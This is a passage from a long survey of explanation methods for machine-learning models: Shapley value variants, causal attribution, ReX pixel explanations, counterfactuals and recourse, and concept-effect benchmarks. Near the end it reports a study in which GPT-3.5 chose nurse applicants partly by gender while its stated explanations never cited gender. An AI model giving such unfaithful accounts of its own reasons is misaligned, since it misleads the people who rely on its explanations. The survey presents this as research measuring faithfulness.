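Aas and colleagues note that features in real data are rarely independent, and that explanations which assume independence can be very wrong even for a linear model. They measure the error against the conditional values, which they take as the quantity to estimate, so this argument alone would not persuade Janzing. A stronger objection, which Chen and colleagues credit to Christopher Frye and co-authors, is that breaking the dependence between features means running the model on impossible cases. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of age and possession of a driving licence, where the marginal average can include ten-year-olds with licences. The model may have no defined output for such a case, and then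 the marginal value is undefined too, as *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes.

To compute v({2}) in the example, the marginal method sets feature 2 to 1 and draws feature 1 from its whole distribution. About one draw in six lands at least three standard deviations from feature 1's mean when feature 2 is 1. These draws do no harm here, because the model returns feature 1 everywhere. But suppose a second model returns feature 1 and adds 20 whenever feature 1 is at least 3 below feature 2. That happens in about one real case in a million, so the two models almost always agree on real data. The second model's marginal values are about (0.77, 0.23), while its conditional values stay at (0.6, 0.4).

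The value of 0.23 is accurate because the second model does use feature 2. It is nearly useless for understanding how the model treats real cases, but an engineer worried about strange inputs might find it useful.

Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation that can be at least partly remedied, whereas he thinks conditional values are flawed in principle. If feature 1 causes feature 2, he counts only the order in which feature 1 comes first, which gives (1, 0) in the example. If feature 2 causes feature 1, he counts only the opposite order, which gives (0.2, 0.8). The conditional answer, (0.6, 0.4), is the average of the two. He concludes that conditional values treat a correlation as causation in both directions at once, even when a third variable causes both features and neither feature causes the other.

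The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if the reader interprets the values causally. A reader could instead take 0.4 as a measure of information, since an observer who learns only feature 2 can already predict an output of 0.8. The values also don't require two contradictory graphs, because counting both orders gives (0.6, 0.4) as the causal answer for the single graph in which feature 2 causes feature 1.

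### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues hold that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application, and their experiments with loans and genes favoured a different method in each case. They also trained a linear model on 25,535 participants in an American health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. The marginal value of body mass index was zero, as it must be for a feature the model doesn't use. Conditional values gave it a share of the prediction and reduced the shares of the other features, because it correlates with them.

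They suggest this could help an auditor detect a model that depends on a sensitive feature indirectly, through its correlates, but add that a simple correlation analysis would also work. An auditor who reported that the model "uses race" because race received conditional credit would repeat the mistake that Rudin attributes to ProPublica.

Suppose the two features in the example are the activity levels of two genes, and researchers want to know which one affects a drug response. If gene 2 does, the conditional credit of 0.4 is a useful lead that marginal values would miss, but if gene 1 does, it is a false lead. The credit is the same in both cases because the calculation uses only the model and the distribution of the features, not the drug response. "True to the data" therefore means true to the correlations among the features, which may or may not help researchers identify the right gene.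 In their gene experiment, Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the original fitting method, the Lasso, with the Elastic Net, which spreads weight across each correlated group. The model then gave weight to the correlated genes, so marginal values could show the credit spread among them.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* lists marginal and conditional SHAP among the methods that give weight to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise in another feature. In Martin and Haufe's diabetes example, breakfast carbohydrate is a suppressor variable.

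### Causal values and indirect effects

Heskes, Sijben, Bucur and Claassen proposed causal values in *Causal Shapley Values* because people usually want an explanation to take account of causes in the world. They trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December 2012. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both days, and marginal values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, crediting temperature almost entirely. But 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Causal values, computed on the assumption that season affects the weather, credited both season and temperature and gave different explanations for the two days.

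The method also splits each contribution in two. The direct effect of a feature is the change in expected output when the feature is set to its actual value and the distribution of the other unknown features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution changes in response. In the example, suppose feature 2 is the season, which causes feature 1, the temperature. If the season becomes known first, its direct effect is 0, because the model doesn't use it, and its indirect effect is 0.8, because it shifts the expected temperature. If it becomes known second, it adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, season gets an indirect effect of 0.4 and temperature a direct effect of 0.6. Marginal values can contain only direct effects.

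This is more informative than the conditional result, even though the totals match, because it shows how the credit reaches a feature that the model ignores. A causal value depends on the assumed causal graph as well as the model. The same function gets (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.4) depending on the graph, so an analyst who draws an arrow the wrong way gets a different explanation of the same model. Instead of a full graph, the method needs only a partial causal order and a judgement about whether any remaining correlation comes from a common cause or from mutual influence. Heskes and colleagues leave it to future user studies to establish whether the explanations meet practitioners' needs.

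An asymmetric variant counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. It gives season 0.8 and temperature 0.2, so most of the credit goes to the root cause. However, its values can change when the causal graph gains an arrow that has no causal effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes". When the output is 1, each feature gets ¼. Adding an arrow from feature 1 to feature 2 with zero causal effect changes the asymmetric values to 0 and ½.

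Another approach gives credit to the arrows of the graph instead of the features. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes a version where the credits add up to the same total across any cut through the graph. In the example, temperature is 0.8 times season plus other influences, which supply the remaining 0.2. The arrow from season to temperature gets a credit of 0.8, the arrow from the other influences gets 0.2, and the arrow from temperature to the output gets 1. A cut next to the model gives the marginal answer, and a cut at the root causes gives the asymmetric one. Seen this way, much of the dispute is about where along the causal chain to assign the credit.

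### Practice in 2026

Recent papers disagree on which value function is standard. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal one the most common, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says conditional values have become standard. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use marginal values by default. Conditional values require an estimate of how the missing features are distributed given each subset of known ones. The same paper notes that existing tools don't provide confidence intervals with established guarantees for the conditional importances they report.

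Strong correlation between features causes trouble whichever side one takes. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that ranking two collinear features amounts to a coin flip. If the correlation in the example were close to 1, training might as easily have produced a model that returns feature 2, with marginal values of (0, 1). Caraker et al. propose averaging SHAP values over many models, which would give each feature about half. The average would be more stable, but it would describe the collection of models rather than the one in use.

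Giving credit to groups of features avoids some of this. Aas and colleagues proposed combining the Shapley values of dependent features, and *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while grouped attributions can succeed. In the example, the pair gets 1 under every treatment because it contains all the features. In a larger model, a group's share would still depend on how one treats the features outside it.

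### The impossibility theorems

Even a user who has settled on a value function may draw the wrong conclusion from the resulting attributions. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model would respond to changes in its input. Their result applies to methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline, and linear, meaning that the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. The proof also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, with room for functions made of many straight pieces, as neural networks easily are.

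A variant of the example shows how this can happen. Keep f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and let a second model g also ignore feature 2. It returns 4x₁ when x₁ is between −½ and ½, 3 − 2x₁ above that range, and −3 − 2x₁ below it. Both models return 1 at the input (1, 1) and average 0 over the data, so both have marginal values of (1, 0). But raising feature 1 slightly raises the output of f and lowers the output of g. Anyone who predicts the direction of this change from the attribution alone must give the same answer for both models, and so will be wrong about one of them. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the chances of being right about f and about g still add up to one. A deletion test that replaces feature 1 with draws from the data can't distinguish the models either, since the average output falls from 1 to 0 in both.

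The same problem affects two common uses of attribution. One is recourse, where a person wants to know which change would improve the decision. An applicant told that feature 1 contributed +1 to a risk score might lower that feature a little, which under g would raise the risk. The other is checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the snow in the wolf photographs. A model that returns x₁³ − x₁ depends on feature 1 alone, but at the input (1, 1) it returns 0, which is also its average, so its marginal values are (0, 0). The meaning of a zero also depends on the value function. *Null importance* (2026) proves that a feature with no causal effect has a causal Shapley value of zero, but a feature with a value of zero may still have an effect, as in this model.

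The theorems are about how little methods that are both complete and linear may reveal, and such methods do exist. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, misdescribes the theorems as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together. The theorems also establish what can happen within a class of models, not how often it happens in a particular trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional SHAP to future work.

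Marginal values still have several uses. If the model is linear, with weight βⱼ on feature j, the feature's marginal value is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μⱼ is the feature's average. Anyone who knows xⱼ and μⱼ can work out the weight, unless the two are equal, and so predict the effect of any change to the feature. The loan experiment of Chen and colleagues used logistic regression, which is linear on the log-odds scale, so its success doesn't show that marginal values would guide applicants equally well if the model were a neural network.

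The gradient correctly gives the effect of very small changes for any smooth model. The theorems don't apply to it because it isn't complete. At the input (1, 1), the slope with respect to feature 1 is 1 for f and −2 for g. The gradient is unreliable for larger changes. Extending g's slope from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 0 predicts an output of 3, but the actual output is 0.

The most direct method is to choose a change of interest and run the model on it. When feature 1 goes from 0.9 to 1.1, f rises from 0.9 to 1.1 and g falls from 1.2 to 0.8, which answers the question the attribution left open. Bilodeau and colleagues find that, once the task is defined this concretely, repeated evaluations of the model can outperform more complex attribution methods. For a rejected borrower, that would mean rerunning the model with the corrected utilization figure. The method covers only the changes that someone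 thinks to try.

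## Minimal causes and counterfactual changes

Two groups of methods automatically search for the changes worth trying and return a short list instead of a score for every feature. Methods based on the theory of actual causality look for a smallest set of features that accounts for the output. Counterfactual explanations identify a smallest change to the input that would have produced a different output.

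### Actual causes and their responsibility

The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. If a model answers "yes" when either of two features is present, and an input has both, this test counts neither feature as a cause, because removing either one alone would not change the answer.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solved this by allowing other changes to come first. For a model whose inputs are yes-or-no features that can be set independently, a feature is an actual cause of the output if there is a set W of other features such that changing all or part of W leaves the output as it was, while changing W and the feature together changes it. W can be empty. Hana Chockler and Halpern then defined the feature's responsibility as

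responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

where k is the size of the smallest such W. A feature that is not an actual cause has responsibility 0.

In the example, W can be feature 2. Removing feature 2 alone leaves the answer at "yes", and removing both features changes it to "no". So k is 1, and feature 1 has responsibility ½. By the same reasoning, feature 2 also has responsibility ½. If the model instead needs both features to answer "yes", removing either one changes the answer, so each has responsibility 1. Shapley values don't distinguish these two models, because each feature gets ½ in both if an absent feature counts as 0.

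Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, gives an example with four yes-or-no features, where a classifier returns 0 for the input (1, 0, 0, 1). Changing the first feature alone changes the output to 1, so that feature has responsibility 1. The output stays at 0 if only the second feature is changed, or only the third and fourth, but becomes 1 if all three of these are changed. If no smaller set of other changes would let the second feature make this difference, its responsibility is 1/3.

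Responsibility would also have helped the loan applicant whose short credit history and high utilization together raised the log-odds of default by 4, though neither did so alone. Late payments added 3 and recent inquiries 2.5, for a total of 9.5. Suppose the lender refuses anyone for whom these factors add more than 6. Correcting either the history or the utilization figure brings the total down to 5.5, so each has responsibility 1. Late payments and inquiries each have responsibility ½, because the applicant would have to correct both. A notice based on responsibility would therefore list the two factors that the bank's method left out. But if the lender refused only above 9, correcting any one of the four would be enough, so all would have responsibility 1. Responsibility depends on how many features must change, not on how much each contributes, so it can leave a lender with no way to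 pick the principal reasons.

In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) tested explanation tools on randomly generated logical formulas by comparing each tool's output with the exact responsibility of every variable. Their own tool, B-ReX, did best. On formulas in which making a variable true can turn the result false, its accuracy on the top-ranked variables ranged from 0.34 to 0.78, compared with 0.15 to 0.40 for Shapley values. Part of this gap reflects a difference in definitions, because B-ReX is designed to approximate responsibility and Shapley values are not.

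### How ReX finds a sufficient set of pixels

Computing responsibility exactly is intractable for large inputs. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, approximate it with a tool called ReX. They let each pixel either keep its original value or take a fixed masking value. An explanation is a set of pixels that gets the original label when all other pixels are masked, while no smaller subset of it does. ReX needs only the model's outputs, not its weights.

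ReX first cuts the image at random into four rectangles and runs the model on every combination of visible and masked rectangles. From the results it computes a responsibility for each rectangle. It then takes a combination that kept the label and cuts each of its rectangles into four, one at a time, while leaving the others in the combination visible. This continues until the pieces are smaller than 10 pixels or all four have equal responsibility. Because the first cut affects the result, ReX repeats the process from 20 random starting cuts and averages the scores to rank all pixels. Finally, it reveals pixels on a masked image in order of rank and stops when the model gives the original label.

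In its last step, ReX runs the model on the selected pixels alone and confirms that it returns the same label. A poor pixel ranking therefore makes the set larger, but the set is still sufficient for the label. This check doesn't guarantee that the set is minimal. Confirming that would require ruling out every smaller subset, a problem that Chockler and colleagues prove is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

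The ranking itself has an odd feature. The paper's algorithm uses 1/(1 + k), but its formal definition of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains the pixel. On the example with two features, both present, the formulas give opposite rankings of the two models:

| Model | Shapley value of each feature | 1/(1 + k) | 1/size of smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
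| Either feature is enough | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Both features are needed | ½ | 1 | ½ |

The third column measures how much the output depends on a feature, and the last measures how close the feature comes to being sufficient by itself. Since ReX looks for sufficient sets, the formal definition seems to suit it better.

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with up to eight other tools on three networks and four image datasets. To make the results comparable, they applied the final step of ReX to every tool's pixel ranking. ReX found the smallest sets of pixels in every comparison. On ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, its sets covered 3 to 4% of the image on average, compared with 5 to 11% for LIME and 66 to 77% for Kernel SHAP. On a vision transformer, a network built on attention, the ReX sets covered 14 to 22%.

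Results on other measures were more mixed. In the insertion test, which reveals pixels in order of rank and records how quickly the model's confidence rises, LIME beat ReX on the vision transformer for all four sets of images. ReX also did much worse than several gradient-based methods on the deletion test. Chockler and colleagues reply that a low deletion score is the wrong goal when an image contains several sufficient sets. In a photograph of a starfish, ReX found four separate patches that were each enough for the label, so deleting one leaves three. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree for the same reason. The reply is fair for a tool that claims only to find sufficient sets, but a user who sees one patch highlighted may well assume that the label depended on it.

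ReX also shares a problem with deletion tests, because it gives the model inputs unlike any in the training data. Chockler and colleagues argue that covering some pixels doesn't change the others, and that a photograph with something in front of its subject is a valid input. This argument is more convincing for a photograph with one patch covered than for one with 97% of its pixels masked.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

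Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show that a set of pixels sufficient for a label when everything else is masked can become insufficient when slightly less is masked. ResNet50 labels one of their photographs "ladybug", and ReX finds a small set of pixels that is enough for this label. Revealing a few more pixels of the photograph (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changes the label to "eft", a young newt. Revealing the whole photograph changes it back to "ladybug".

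The network's confidence can also be very low on a sufficient set, because the set only has to make the right label the most probable of a thousand. For example, the network labels a photograph of a washbasin with confidence 0.6 and gives the photograph's sufficient set the same label with confidence 0.04.

Kelly and Chockler add two stronger kinds of explanation. A set is necessary if masking it in the full image changes the label, and complete if it is both sufficient and necessary and no smaller part of it is both. The definitions can also require the model's confidence in the label to reach a chosen fraction of its confidence on the original image. In the model that needs only one of two features, each feature alone is sufficient, but only the pair is necessary, so only the pair is complete. To find a complete set in a photograph, their algorithm goes down the ReX ranking, revealing each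 pixel on a blank image and masking it in the original. It stops when the revealed pixels get the label with enough confidence and the remaining pixels no longer do.

The label a network gives the remaining pixels can be informative. When the algorithm removed the complete set from the washbasin photograph, the network classified the rest as "toilet seat". It classified the rest of a colobus monkey photograph as "guenon", another monkey, which suggests that the removed area around the muzzle distinguishes the two species. However, the algorithm needed 82% of the washbasin photograph to restore the original confidence exactly. Across three networks and three sets of images, a sufficient set took up about 4% of the image with ReX and 14% with LIME. A complete set with the original confidence took up about 53% with ReX and 54% with LIME, so ReX has nearly no advantage when the set must reproduce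 the confidence as well as the label.

A much stronger guarantee would be that the chosen features preserve the label whatever values the other features take. Kelly and Chockler prove that sets with this guarantee are the same as the abductive explanations used in formal-logic analysis of classifiers. Existing logical methods can compute these sets efficiently only for restricted models, such as linear ones, not image classifiers. Kelly and Chockler's algorithm tests only the images it creates, so its sets don't have this guarantee. Researchers have pursued similar guarantees for networks that classify by prototypes.

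### Counterfactual explanations

People refused a loan usually care more about what would have led to approval than about which facts were sufficient for the refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling them what would have led to approval. For example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 would be told that they would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. They wrote in response to the European Union's data protection law, and argued that such a statement can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without any account of the model's internal logic.

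To generate such statements, they search for a new input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the actual input, f the model, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises straying from the actual case. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation. This is the typical distance of people's values from the median, so a change counts as small if the feature varies widely in the data.

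Suppose a lender computes a score of income minus 1.5 times debt, in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who reaches 30. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £10,000 scores 15. The median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt. Raising income to £45,000 brings the score to 30 at a distance of 15/10 = 1.5. Paying off the whole debt also brings it to 30, but at a distance of 10/4 = 2.5. No mixture of the two has a distance below 1.5, so the explanation includes only income. If d instead added up the squares of the scaled changes, the nearest solution would be an income of about £41,000 and a debt of about £7,400. Wachter and colleagues prefer the sum without squares because it tends to change few features, which makes the result easier to communicate.

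The choice of distance also mattered in their experiment on law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, and searched for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, some solutions had impossible grade-point averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. With their preferred distance, the solutions changed only the exam score, except for the two black students, whose race also changed to white. One of these two would have had an average prediction if they had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

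### What a flipped output proves

A counterfactual that flips the output is true of the model, and rerunning the model confirms it, but it describes only one way to change the output. "Your income was too low" omits the applicant's debt, even though the applicant would also have been approved without the debt. This matters for an auditor, as the law students' predictions show. The counterfactuals for the black students changed their race, which proves that their predictions depended on it. Race stayed the same in the white students' counterfactuals, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this doesn't show race was irrelevant to their predictions, because the same network's output was easier to change through the exam score.

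One remedy is to give several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues start the search from different random points, keep the different solutions and suggest choosing among them by what the person can change. A set containing both the higher income and the cleared debt reveals more about the model than either alone. It also helps an applicant who can't earn more but can repay the debt. But even a long list can miss a dependency, and a list that covered everything would no longer be brief.

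Unrealistic inputs are the other difficulty, especially for images. A well-known attack on image classifiers searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and often finds one that people can barely see. Wachter and colleagues count such changes as counterfactuals. They describe the network's behaviour accurately, but someone who wants to know why a photograph was labelled "cardinal" learns almost nothing from a faint pattern of noise. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual should be possible as well as close to the original input. For tables, they restrict each feature to its range in the training data, though a combination of ordinary values can still be impossible. For images, they wrote in 2017 that counterfactuals could not be used reliably until there were better ways to describe what real images are like.

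*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) calls an image counterfactual faithful if it is realistic, if similar images nearby also get the new label, and if the change points straight across the model's decision boundary. These conditions can't be checked directly in so many dimensions, so the paper retrains a second model and measures how many of the successful counterfactuals change its label too. This filters out noise that works on only one set of weights, but it would also filter out a true counterfactual that exposes a fault peculiar to the first model, which an engineer might be looking for. Requiring realism can also hide faults. If a model adds 20 to its output for a rare combination of features, a search limited to common combinations will not find that behavior.

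*Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes the model instead of the search. It uses counterfactuals during training, so that the finished model's own counterfactuals are more realistic and respect limits on which features a person can change. The paper reports that this also makes models more robust to adversarial attacks. The approach avoids a conflict between realism and faithfulness, since the realistic counterfactuals are true of the new model, but it can't explain a model that is already in use. (For text, researchers edit sentences to make realistic counterfactuals, and average over many of them to estimate the effect of a concept.)

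### When one change causes another

Wachter and colleagues' definition holds every other variable constant. They defend this for people who want to check their records, because a clerk who mistypes an income figure doesn't alter the debt figure. They add that a lender would struggle to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. But someone who plans to act on the explanation has to consider how changing one variable may affect others.

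Suppose the applicant raises their income to £45,000 by taking a course and borrows £4,000 to pay for it. Their debt is now £14,000 and their score is 45 − 21 = 24, so the lender refuses again. The counterfactual was true of the model, but taking the course did not produce the input it described, because the debt changed too. A counterfactual can also overstate the change needed. If every extra £1,000 of income leads the applicant to pay off £200 of debt, each £1,000 adds 1.3 points to the score instead of 1, and an income of about £41,500 is enough.

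Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to obtain a better decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue for basing it on interventions instead of counterfactual explanations alone. In the example, this means choosing an action, such as raising income, using a causal graph to work out its effect on debt, and then running the model on the new values. The smallest sufficient action can differ from the smallest change in the input, because the action can cause some of the changes without further effort.

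The result depends on accurate causal knowledge. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) uses probabilities to account for uncertainty in that knowledge. If £200 is only the median repayment for each extra £1,000, about half of the applicants who reach £41,500 will have paid off less than the calculation assumed, and the lender will refuse them. A careful adviser would recommend a higher income and state the chance of approval. The advice also depends on the lender keeping the same model until the applicant returns.

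## The effect of a human-readable concept on a prediction

A concept is a property that people can name and that an input can express in many ways. A concept effect is the average change in a model's output when one concept in the input changes and the rest stays fixed. Recourse and counterfactual explanations change features that have their own place in the input, such as an income figure, but concepts in a text rarely do. For example, a restaurant owner might want to know how much good food raises the star rating that a model predicts from a review. "Delicious", "best soup in town" and "we finished every plate" all express good food, so deleting one of these phrases would measure only that phrase's effect.

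### Average and individual effects

Let f be the model, X a review drawn from the data and C a concept that changes from c to c′. Then

average effect = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

where do again means setting the concept instead of observing it. For a single review x,

individual effect = f(x′) − f(x)

where x′ is the review that the same person would have written after the same visit if only C had been different.

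Suppose a model predicts a restaurant review's star rating by starting at 2, adding 1 if the review describes good food and adding 2 if it describes good service. Of 100 reviews, 50 describe good food and 50 describe bad food. Well-run restaurants tend to have both good food and good service, so 40 of the first 50 also describe good service, but only 10 of the second 50 do. The average prediction is 4.6 stars for the good-food reviews and 2.4 for the others. The gap is 2.2 stars, but the effect of food is only 1. The other 1.2 comes from service, which is a confounder because it varies with food and also affects the prediction.

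Editing a review avoids this. Changing "The soup was wonderful, but the waiter ignored us" to "The soup was cold and bland, and the waiter ignored us" lowers the predicted rating from 3 stars to 2, so bad food has an individual effect of −1. In this model the effect is the same size for every review. If the model instead gave the extra star for good food only when the service was also good, changing the food in this review would have no effect. The average effect of good food over all 100 reviews would then be half a star, even though the effect for each review would be either zero or one star.

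### Restaurant reviews that people rewrote

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to make such edits to 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit was meant to change only one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or not mentioned. With the originals, this gave 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled each text for the four concepts, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

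The researchers trained several language models to predict the star rating, using only one version of each review so that the models could not learn the effects by comparing versions. Running a model on both versions of a test review then gives the individual effect. The averages for one of the models, BERT, are close to the changes in the workers' own ratings for food and noise, but not for the other two concepts:

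| Concept changed from negative to positive | Change in BERT's predicted stars | Change in people's stars |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

A faithful explanation of BERT would report 1.42 for service, even though people change their ratings by less than a star.

Abraham and colleagues then tested how well existing explanation methods could estimate these effects without using the edited reviews. One method subtracts the average output for bad-food reviews from the average for good-food reviews, which is the confounded comparison above. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from the concept labels, then measures how the predicted output changes when one label changes. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the model's hidden representation and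 removes the directions the classifier uses. CausaLM trains a new version of the language model to remove the concept while keeping a likely confounder. ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to divide the prediction among concepts, and TCAV measures how the output changes along a concept direction inside the network.

The baseline is much simpler. To estimate the effect of bad food on the model's prediction for a review, it finds another real review with bad food and the same labels for service, ambiance and noise, and runs the model on it. Abraham and colleagues call this an approximate counterfactual.

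The model outputs a probability for each star rating, and an effect is a list of changes in those probabilities, so they measured the errors in three ways. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the estimated and actual effects, the norm difference compares only their sizes, and L2 distance depends on both. For example, if a concept changes the probabilities of "negative" and "positive" by (−0.4, +0.4) and a method estimates (−0.2, +0.2), the cosine distance is 0 and the other two are both 0.28.

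The baseline did best at capturing both the direction and size of a concept's effect. INLP tied with it on cosine distance, and S-Learner was the only other method to match the best result on any measure. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the baseline and S-Learner use predicted labels for all four concepts and are given the change to estimate, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM have neither. INLP and CausaLM are also designed only to estimate the effect of removing a concept. Still, the baseline did well without examining the model's internals, which suggests that running the model on a text with the right content matters more than a sophisticated analysis of a text with the wrong content.

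### Counterfactuals written by a language model

Paying people to rewrite reviews is expensive, so *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses language models instead. The paper prompts ChatGPT to change one concept and names the confounders to leave alone. It explains five models this way and averages the three error measures over all 24 possible changes to the four concepts. ChatGPT's edits had an error of 0.32, or 0.30 when the prompt included a few examples, compared with 0.58 for the approximate counterfactuals. T5, a much smaller language model trained on the pairs that people had written, had the lowest error, 0.28, but it needs such pairs for training.

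Writing a new text for every explanation is slow, so they also developed a better way to choose among existing reviews, which is up to 1,000 times faster. They trained an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, to place a review close to ChatGPT's counterfactuals for it and far from versions in which ChatGPT had changed the wrong concept. The nearest real review with the desired value then serves as the counterfactual. This method had an error of 0.52. When they added the human-written counterfactuals to the pool, the error fell to 0.09, so most of the error came from the pool lacking a good match, not from the encoder failing to find one. Averaging over ten matches or ten rewrites reduced the error of every method, for example from 0.52 to 0.46 for the trained encoder.

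Gat and colleagues also proposed a weaker requirement than estimating the sizes of effects correctly. An explanation method is order-faithful if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger effect on the model. Comparing raw averages can fail this requirement. Suppose the restaurant model ignores food but still adds 2 stars for good service, and also adds 1 star if the restaurant was quiet. Quietness is unrelated to the other concepts. With the same 100 reviews, good food appears to be worth 1.2 stars and quietness 1, though the true effects are 0 and 1. Gat and colleagues prove that methods using approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, but the proof assumes that the model's expected output is the same for an approximate counterfactual as for the true one.

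### A benchmark with known causes

Whether language models' edits meet that condition depends on what counts as the true counterfactual. In CEBaB, it is the text a crowdworker wrote. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the researchers control how each text is generated. It has three tasks: detecting a disease from a forum post, rating job applicants from their personal statements, and predicting whether a nurse will experience violence at work. For each task, equations determine the values of at least eight concepts from their causes and random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text from these values, a template and an invented persona. To make a counterfactual, the researchers keep the noise, template and persona the same, change one concept, recompute every concept it influences, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

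Both benchmarks use the average of the same three error measures. The error levels are not comparable between columns, since the tasks and explained models differ, but the order of the methods is:

| Source of the counterfactual | Error on the restaurant reviews | Error on LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the text | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Real text with the same concept labels | 0.58 | 0.45 |
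| Nearest text by a general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Nearest text by an encoder trained on the task | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Rewriting was the best of the four on the earlier benchmark but the worst on LIBERTy. There it ordered pairs of concept changes correctly 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 74% for the task-trained encoder. Toker and colleagues conclude that the earlier benchmark measured how well language models imitate human editing, which they do easily for short reviews, rather than how well they estimate causal effects.

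This may be too harsh on the earlier results. An edit that changes only the quality of the food is a reasonable counterfactual for measuring how the model responds to food alone. In LIBERTy, changing a job applicant's gender can also change their education and work experience, so the reference effect includes the effects of those changes. A language model that edits the statement has to estimate how much education would change without access to the equations that determine it, while the matching methods choose from texts produced by those equations. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model responds to gender itself would want education held fixed, and neither result shows which method would work best for that.

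The advantage of the task-trained encoder also depends on the model being explained. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa, which was trained on the same task, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, for which simply matching concept labels gave 0.53. The encoder probably judges similarity much as other models trained on the task do, which would help less with GPT-4o. Toker and colleagues report that the best methods still leave much room for improvement. They also compared lists of the three most influential concepts for three combinations of task and model, and no method got all three lists right.

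The benchmark can also directly measure how sensitive the explained models are to each concept. On job applications, GPT-4o responded less to race, gender and age than the three models trained on the task, and the researchers suggest that its developers trained it to be less sensitive to these concepts. On the workplace-violence task, however, GPT-4o responded more to race than the other four models did.

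### Comparing stated reasons with concept effects

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and concept effects provide a way to check these explanations. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

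They turned this into a general measure. For each concept in a question, they computed

concept effect = average over the edited versions of KL(answers to the edited question ‖ answers to the original)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the edit leaves the answers unchanged. They also computed how often the model's explanations, for the original question and the edited ones, cite the concept as an influence. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts, so it is high if the model often cites the concepts that move its answers and rarely cites the others. (Causal diagnosticity tests the faithfulness tests themselves, by contrast.)

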